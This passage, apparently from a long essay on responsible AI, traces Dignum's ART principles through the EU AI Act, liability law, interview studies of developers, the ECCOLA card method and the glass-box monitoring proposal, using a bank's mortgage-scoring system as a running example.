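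If a software company builds the system and the bank buys it, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Before selling the system, the provider must assess and reduce the risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, make human oversight possible and show that the system conforms to the Act. Afterwards it must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs, assess the effect on customers' fundamental rights and tell applicants that it is using AI. A bank that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

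If the bank refuses a loan on the basis of the system's output, the applicant can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right comes close to accountability in ART. Regulators can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach of the main high-risk duties. However, the applicant may not learn how the bank interpreted fairness. The bank sends the results of its rights assessment to a regulator but does not have to publish its norm for fairness. Design for values would require it to publish that norm so that others could dispute it.

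The division of duties between provider and deployer resembles Dignum's chain of responsibility, but this is weak evidence that her work influenced the Act. European product-safety law had divided duties among manufacturers, importers and distributors for years before 2017, and the Act follows that model. The expert group's influence is easier to establish. Recital 27 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the group's seven requirements by name as "non-binding ethical principles" that contribute to the design of trustworthy AI. Several of them, including human oversight, data governance, transparency and robustness, have counterparts among the binding duties for high-risk systems. Environmental well-being mostly does not, and the Act leaves much of it to voluntary codes of conduct.

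The mortgage lender does not yet have to comply with the high-risk rules. They were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026, but that year the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the dates as they now stand:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
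| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and most provisions on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans, and a transparency duty for certain content-generating systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including credit assessment |
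| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the new bans cover harmful uses such as intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows the official European standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding duties, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. This is the old difficulty of turning a value into a norm and then into a technical requirement. Lawmakers had agreed on the duties in 2024, but more than two years later engineers still lacked most of the official detail on how to meet them.

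### Who pays for the harm

The AI Act sets rules for companies but does not itself give an injured person a claim for damages. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the claimant proved that the company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The claimant would still have had to prove the damage.

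In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Member states' differing laws still govern fault-based claims, so a mortgage applicant who suspects that a biased system caused a refusal has no common European rule to help prove it.

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to cover software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive, a manufacturer must compensate people for death, injury or property damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault, which addresses part of the responsibility gap. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car could use this rule but would still have to show a defect, although legal presumptions can help where the technology is very complex. The directive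 does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help a borrower who was wrongly refused a loan.

### The charge that guidelines bind nobody

The expert group stated in its draft that the guidelines were not legally binding. Critics thought this made them weak, and some thought it made them harmful. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that principles work in medicine because doctors share a duty to the patient, a long professional history, tested ways of applying the principles and bodies that can punish misconduct. He argued that AI developers had none of these to the same degree. On this view, agreement on a list of principles may hide disagreements that nobody has to resolve.

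Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group with Dignum, had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In April 2019 he accused the group of softening them under pressure from members close to industry. He called the result "ethics washing", meaning that companies could use a debate about ethics to put off regulation. Jobin and colleagues noted the same suspicion about companies' guidelines in general. The draft supports part of Metzinger's account, since it lists "critical concerns" instead of prohibitions, and the group admitted there that its members had not agreed on how serious the concerns were.

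Others expected the guidelines to lead to law. FERMA, the federation of European risk management associations, observed in April 2019 that they were not binding "but could shape future EU legislation". The four near-term concerns in the draft allow a rough test of who was right:

- **Scoring of citizens.** The AI Act bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.
- **Identification without consent.** The Act bans police use of live facial recognition and similar methods in public places, with exceptions for certain serious crimes and threats.
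- **Covert AI.** Providers must design systems such as chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- **Lethal autonomous weapons.** The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

Three of the four concerns became law at least in part, and companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Metzinger's fear that soft guidelines would replace regulation has not come true in the EU. He may have been right about the motives of some of those involved, and the public argument over red lines may have helped produce the bans. Mittelstadt's objection has held up better, since it took legislation with penalties to change companies' obligations.

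The high-risk rules have been less successful. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the 2026 amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only bought itself time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which is nearly the opposite of Metzinger's complaint. Both complaints can be fair, since a duty may be demanding as written but not yet apply to anybody. Until December 2027, a mortgage applicant in the EU must rely mainly on older rules, such as consumer credit, data protection and discrimination law, to hold a bank accountable for its AI.

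## Software companies asked to work by the principles

Dignum's 2019 book offers much less practical guidance than the AI Act, under which a mortgage lender will at least know which records to keep and who has to oversee the system. Yorke-Smith (2020), in *Book Review*, pointed out that the book gives no details of how people should act, although he partly excused this because such details "can hardly be expected from a book about principles". The excuse is generous, given that the book's subtitle is *How to Develop and Use AI in a Responsible Way*. He was more critical of the lack of case studies, which he thought would have illustrated the principles. He also found the audience unclear. Dignum writes about researchers, developers and users of AI, but Yorke-Smith wondered which of them would read such an academic book. Despite these criticisms, Yorke-Smith, who worked at Dignum's former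 university, called the book a valuable contribution.

University teachers have filled part of the gap with their own cases. Besides the Air canada lawsuit, the University of Edinburgh slides use Amsterdam's automated parking control. Students consider its benefits and harms, and what happens if a step goes wrong. The city provides 58 pages to explain the algorithm, which raises the question of how much transparency is useful. According to research cited in the slides, people mostly want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A driver contesting a fine would probably be satisfied with one page that explained why their car was fined and another was not.

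### What developers did about each principle

A group at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland used ART to study working developers. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports on interviews with six people at five companies, ranging from firms with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) reports on interviews with eight people who were building three healthcare prototypes: a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, a diagnostic tool that uses speech recognition, and an indoor navigation tool.

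The researchers used the ART principles to decide what to ask these companies, which were not trying to follow ART. Their framework in *AI Ethics in Industry*, for example, divides responsibility into whether developers feel responsible and whom they regard as responsible. In the five-company study, the researchers tried not to discuss ethics directly, because people understand the word differently. They asked practical questions instead, such as whether the company could trace a decision back to the person who made it. They also distinguished concerns from actions, and considered a company committed to addressing a concern only if it acted on it.

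When asked directly about ethics, all the respondents called it useful, but all said their development practices did not take it into account.

On transparency, all five companies wanted their developers to understand the system, but only three had done anything clear about it, such as studying the training data. Four had taken steps to track who decided what during development, mostly through documentation and audits, which software firms use anyway. Developers saw little reason to show users how a system worked. One said of the workers in a paper plant, "we don't feel that they really need to know, either". Two of the three healthcare teams used components from other suppliers largely as black boxes. The third understood its algorithms in depth and was the only one formally required to provide transparency.

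The healthcare developers understood accountability mainly as keeping data secure and writing code without errors. They had established ways of doing both, but no measures against misuse or unexpected behaviour once the system was running. The respondents in the five-company study had all given some thought to what to do if the system made a mistake in use, though some planned little more than to react and apologise.

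Responsibility had the weakest results. Developers thought about physical harm and largely ignored other kinds. An analyst working on the marginalisation tool accepted that it might misdirect regional funds or lead a school to take useless action, "but no one is going to die because of it". In the five-company study, developers also passed the main responsibility to the user, such as a doctor or factory worker, who was supposed to treat the system's suggestions critically. Vakkuri and colleagues pointed out that the same developers believed users could understand little of the technical detail. In Dignum's chain of responsibility, this placed the main responsibility on the people who knew least about the system.

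The five-company study is also relevant to the AI Act. Its researchers concluded that regulation makes developers deal with ethical issues and raises their awareness of them. They based this on an interview with a respondent at a medical software firm, who said that because the rules were so clear, the company thought about ethics "even less". That rather undermines the claim about awareness, though the interview does support the one about compliance.

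ART itself was part of the trouble. In the healthcare study, Vakkuri and colleagues called responsibility its least accurately defined part, a fair criticism of the 2017 paper they were using. They added the idea that responsibility is an inner attitude, which a developer could test by asking "would I be fine with using my own system?" Their results therefore concern developers' attitudes more than the roles Dignum later had in mind.

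The researchers acknowledged that fourteen interviews in one country cannot represent an industry. They relied on what people told them, so they could not judge how good the documentation was. Because they used ART as their framework, they also left out fairness. Most importantly, none of the companies studied had adopted ART, so the studies cannot show whether it improves software.

Industry practice has changed a lot since 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025, about 80% of which included participants from the United States. It found that awareness had grown, that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, and that companies had adopted more toolkits and guidelines. The Finnish finding that the academic debate had not reached industry is therefore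 out of date. Developers still lack help, however, because training is limited, support from employers is uneven, and the tools often don't fit particular products. The evidence still comes mostly from interviews, and only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments.

### From ART to a deck of cards

The Jyväskylä group blamed much of what it found on a lack of practical methods, and it was already developing one. In early 2018 the researchers had looked for a method for AI ethics, found none and borrowed RESOLVEDD, a strategy from business ethics. Their evaluation of it, *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (2020), also started from ART. Five student teams had to use RESOLVEDD, which got them to discuss ethics and made their development process more transparent, but their commitment quickly vanished once the strategy was no longer compulsory.

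The group then designed its own method, ECCOLA. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2020) write in *ECCOLA* that the first version drew mainly on ART and on ethics guidelines from IEEE, a professional body for engineers. With that version, a team could measure its progress on transparency, accountability and responsibility.

ECCOLA is a deck of 21 cards in eight themes. Many software teams work in short rounds, and they pick the cards that seem relevant to each round. The card on communication, for example, has a note that openness can create trust, followed by questions about what the system is for, whether users know that they are dealing with an AI, and how the team uses their feedback. Team members write notes on the blank half of the card, and their decisions can become requirements for the product. The cards give no answers by design, so a team can still make a bad decision after a thorough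 discussion.

In early 2019 the researchers tried three successive versions of their card-based method on 27 student teams that were inventing products for autonomous shipping. The students' notes showed that they had analysed ethical issues and changed their ideas as a result. But the students found the method cumbersome, and they picked out individual cards instead of following the fixed process in the instructions. The researchers therefore redesigned the deck so that each card could stand alone. Two members of a real blockchain project then used an adapted deck, with about six cards per round, and eight researchers tried the next version at a conference workshop.

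ECCOLA moved away from ART as it developed. From mid-2019 it relied mainly on the EU and IEEE guidelines. *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021) lists the deck's eight themes. They include accountability and add fairness, which ART lacks. Like the EU guidelines, they drop responsibility, the heading that made ART distinctive.

The evidence that ECCOLA works is encouraging but limited. The same 2021 paper reports that it made developers and product managers pay more attention to ethics even when nobody enforced it, which would be a clear improvement on RESOLVEDD. Yet *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) notes that the method had not been analysed further since its development and validation. *ECCOLA* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2021), a longer journal article, describes a shift towards testing in companies. A more basic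 difficulty, which the designers admitted in 2020, is that no benchmark existed for what counts as ethical enough. They could show that teams discussed ethics and recorded their decisions, but not that this improved the software.

Later research has turned to who should do this work. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) acknowledges that case studies have validated ECCOLA but criticizes such methods for depending heavily on the continuing involvement of many stakeholders. It also describes an alternative from Nokia Bell Labs, 22 guidelines that their designers linked to international standards and articles of the AI Act. Fourteen practitioners tried them and found them usable. *Implementing AI ethics in practice and the question of ’who?’* (2025), a follow-up from the Finnish researchers, is based on interviews with managers and developers at three companies.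 The companies divided the work differently, and the researchers propose four general ways of assigning it. ART leaves this question open because its chain of responsibility includes everyone without specifying whose job it is within a company to raise a problem.

### The glass box

ECCOLA is meant to change how developers think, while the glass box, which Aler Tubella and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a way to check what their system does. They designed it for systems that are hard to inspect, perhaps because the model is too complex or the supplier wants to protect a trade secret. People set checkable limits on the system's inputs and outputs without opening the system itself. The bought-in components in the healthcare projects would be good candidates.

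The work has two stages. In the interpretation stage, people turn a value into norms and then into requirements, as in design for values. In the observation stage, they check the system's inputs and outputs against those requirements, for instance with a monitoring program. These checks only work if a machine can verify each requirement quickly and with few resources.

Suppose the bank in the mortgage example keeps its 30% limit and the rule that it may use only data the tax agency also gets. It adds a third norm from the paper, which bars the system from refusing a loan as too risky if the amount is below 70% of what the property would fetch in a forced sale. In that case, the bank could recover its money by selling the property.

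Four customers who each expect to earn $4,000 a month apply for loans.

| Customer | Monthly payment | Loan as share of forced-sale value | Decision | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 (25% of income) | 65% | Refused | Violation, as neither ground for refusal is available |
| B | $1,400 (35%) | 65% | Refused | Allowed, and so would approval be |
| C | $1,000 (25%) | 90% | Refused | Allowed only if the reason was risk |
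| D | $1,000 (25%) | 65% | Approved | Violation if the system also received D's plans to have a child |

The monitor can catch the errors with customers A and D. Customer C's case is harder because the monitor needs the system to report a reason for the refusal, and that may not be the reason that actually produced the decision. This problem arises because the system stays closed. The glass box therefore offers weaker assurance than Dignum's principle of transparency, which requires that people be able to inspect how a system decides.

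Choosing the limits is also difficult. Aler Tubella and colleagues considered capping the mortgage interest rate at one and a half times the central bank's rate. When the central bank charges 4%, the cap is 6%, but when it charges nothing, the lender cannot charge any interest. Setting the cap two percentage points above the central bank's rate avoids this problem, but they thought that cap might be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

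The 2019 paper only sketches the proposal, leaving the formal language for the requirements and the technical implementation to later work, and it reports no trial at a bank. Aler Tubella and colleagues also recognised that such tools need laws behind them, so that somebody has to answer for a violation. Even so, the proposal gives developers something they can program, such as a limit of 30%. Critics often say that value-sensitive design, which Intel and Microsoft have used in some projects according to Vakkuri and colleagues, offers too little practical guidance of this kind.

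### Dignum's later verdict

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence – from Principles to Practice*, a 2022 paper based on a conference keynote, Dignum argued that guidelines should be aimed at the whole system of people, organisations and technology, because only the people in it can take responsibility. Responsible AI makes them responsible for more, including the decision to use AI at all. She suggested impact assessments, more varied development teams and design for values, and said her group was still developing the glass box. She expected that a combination of approaches would be necessary. Her advice was still fairly general for developers who wanted instructions.

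The paper also recommended responsibility to companies as a source of "business differentiation". Three years later, Dignum complained about consulting firms that sold responsible AI for "brand differentiation". In *From Responsible AI to Custodianship of AI* (2025), an essay she first published on LinkedIn on 5 September, she described the term "responsible AI" as "captured and hollowed out". In her view, companies had reduced it to checklists, compliance tools and marketing, and it often reflected a narrow Western outlook. Her two positions are compatible if the commercial advantage comes from real changes in how a company works, but marketing departments could easily borrow her earlier argument.

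Dignum gave no figures for how widespread this is. Deng and colleagues partly support her, since they also want regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance. But they found real progress too, so Dignum probably went too far in calling the language of responsibility "meaningless".

She proposed "custodianship of AI" instead. Like ART, it keeps accountability with people and institutions. Most of its additions apply before a system is built or after it is released. An organisation should first ask why it wants AI at all, consult the public, and involve the people the system will affect in the decision. Before deployment, it should define when it would pause or stop the system, and afterwards it should keep monitoring and correcting it. Staff should have incentives to raise ethical problems as part of their normal work. Custodianship also includes sharing benefits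 and burdens fairly, which ART does not mention.

The stopping rule is the most useful addition. A bank with a glass box could decide before launch how many violations in a month would require it to suspend its mortgage system, and which manager must do so. The essay provides no thresholds and no penalty for ignoring them. Although Dignum insists that custodianship is not a checklist, a consulting firm could easily turn it into one because she presents it under five headings with two short instructions each.

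Dignum's writing in 2026 focuses more on power. In an essay about her February book, *The AI Paradox*, she repeats that only humans can be responsible for consequences. She adds that vague talk of "AI" helps those who want to avoid accountability, because it makes their choices look inevitable. She considers superintelligent machines a less urgent threat than people who give up their responsibility by treating AI as an independent decision-maker.

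In a July interview with the Carnegie Council, an American non-profit that works on ethics in international affairs, Dignum said the public treats AI like the weather, as something people can prepare for but not change. But a very small group of people makes most of the choices about AI, she said, and they can choose not to build a system. She also criticised the preparation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI because the AI company Anthropic had been involved, while civil society and people harmed by AI had had very little say.

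That same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort. Dignum responded with "Pacing is not direction" in *Thinking in Public*, her collection of online essays. In September, after journalists asked her about AI taking control, she wrote that AI would not kill us all but that "handing companies control without accountability might". In 2017 she did not rank the parties along the chain of responsibility, but she now assigns most of the responsibility to the few companies that decide what to build.
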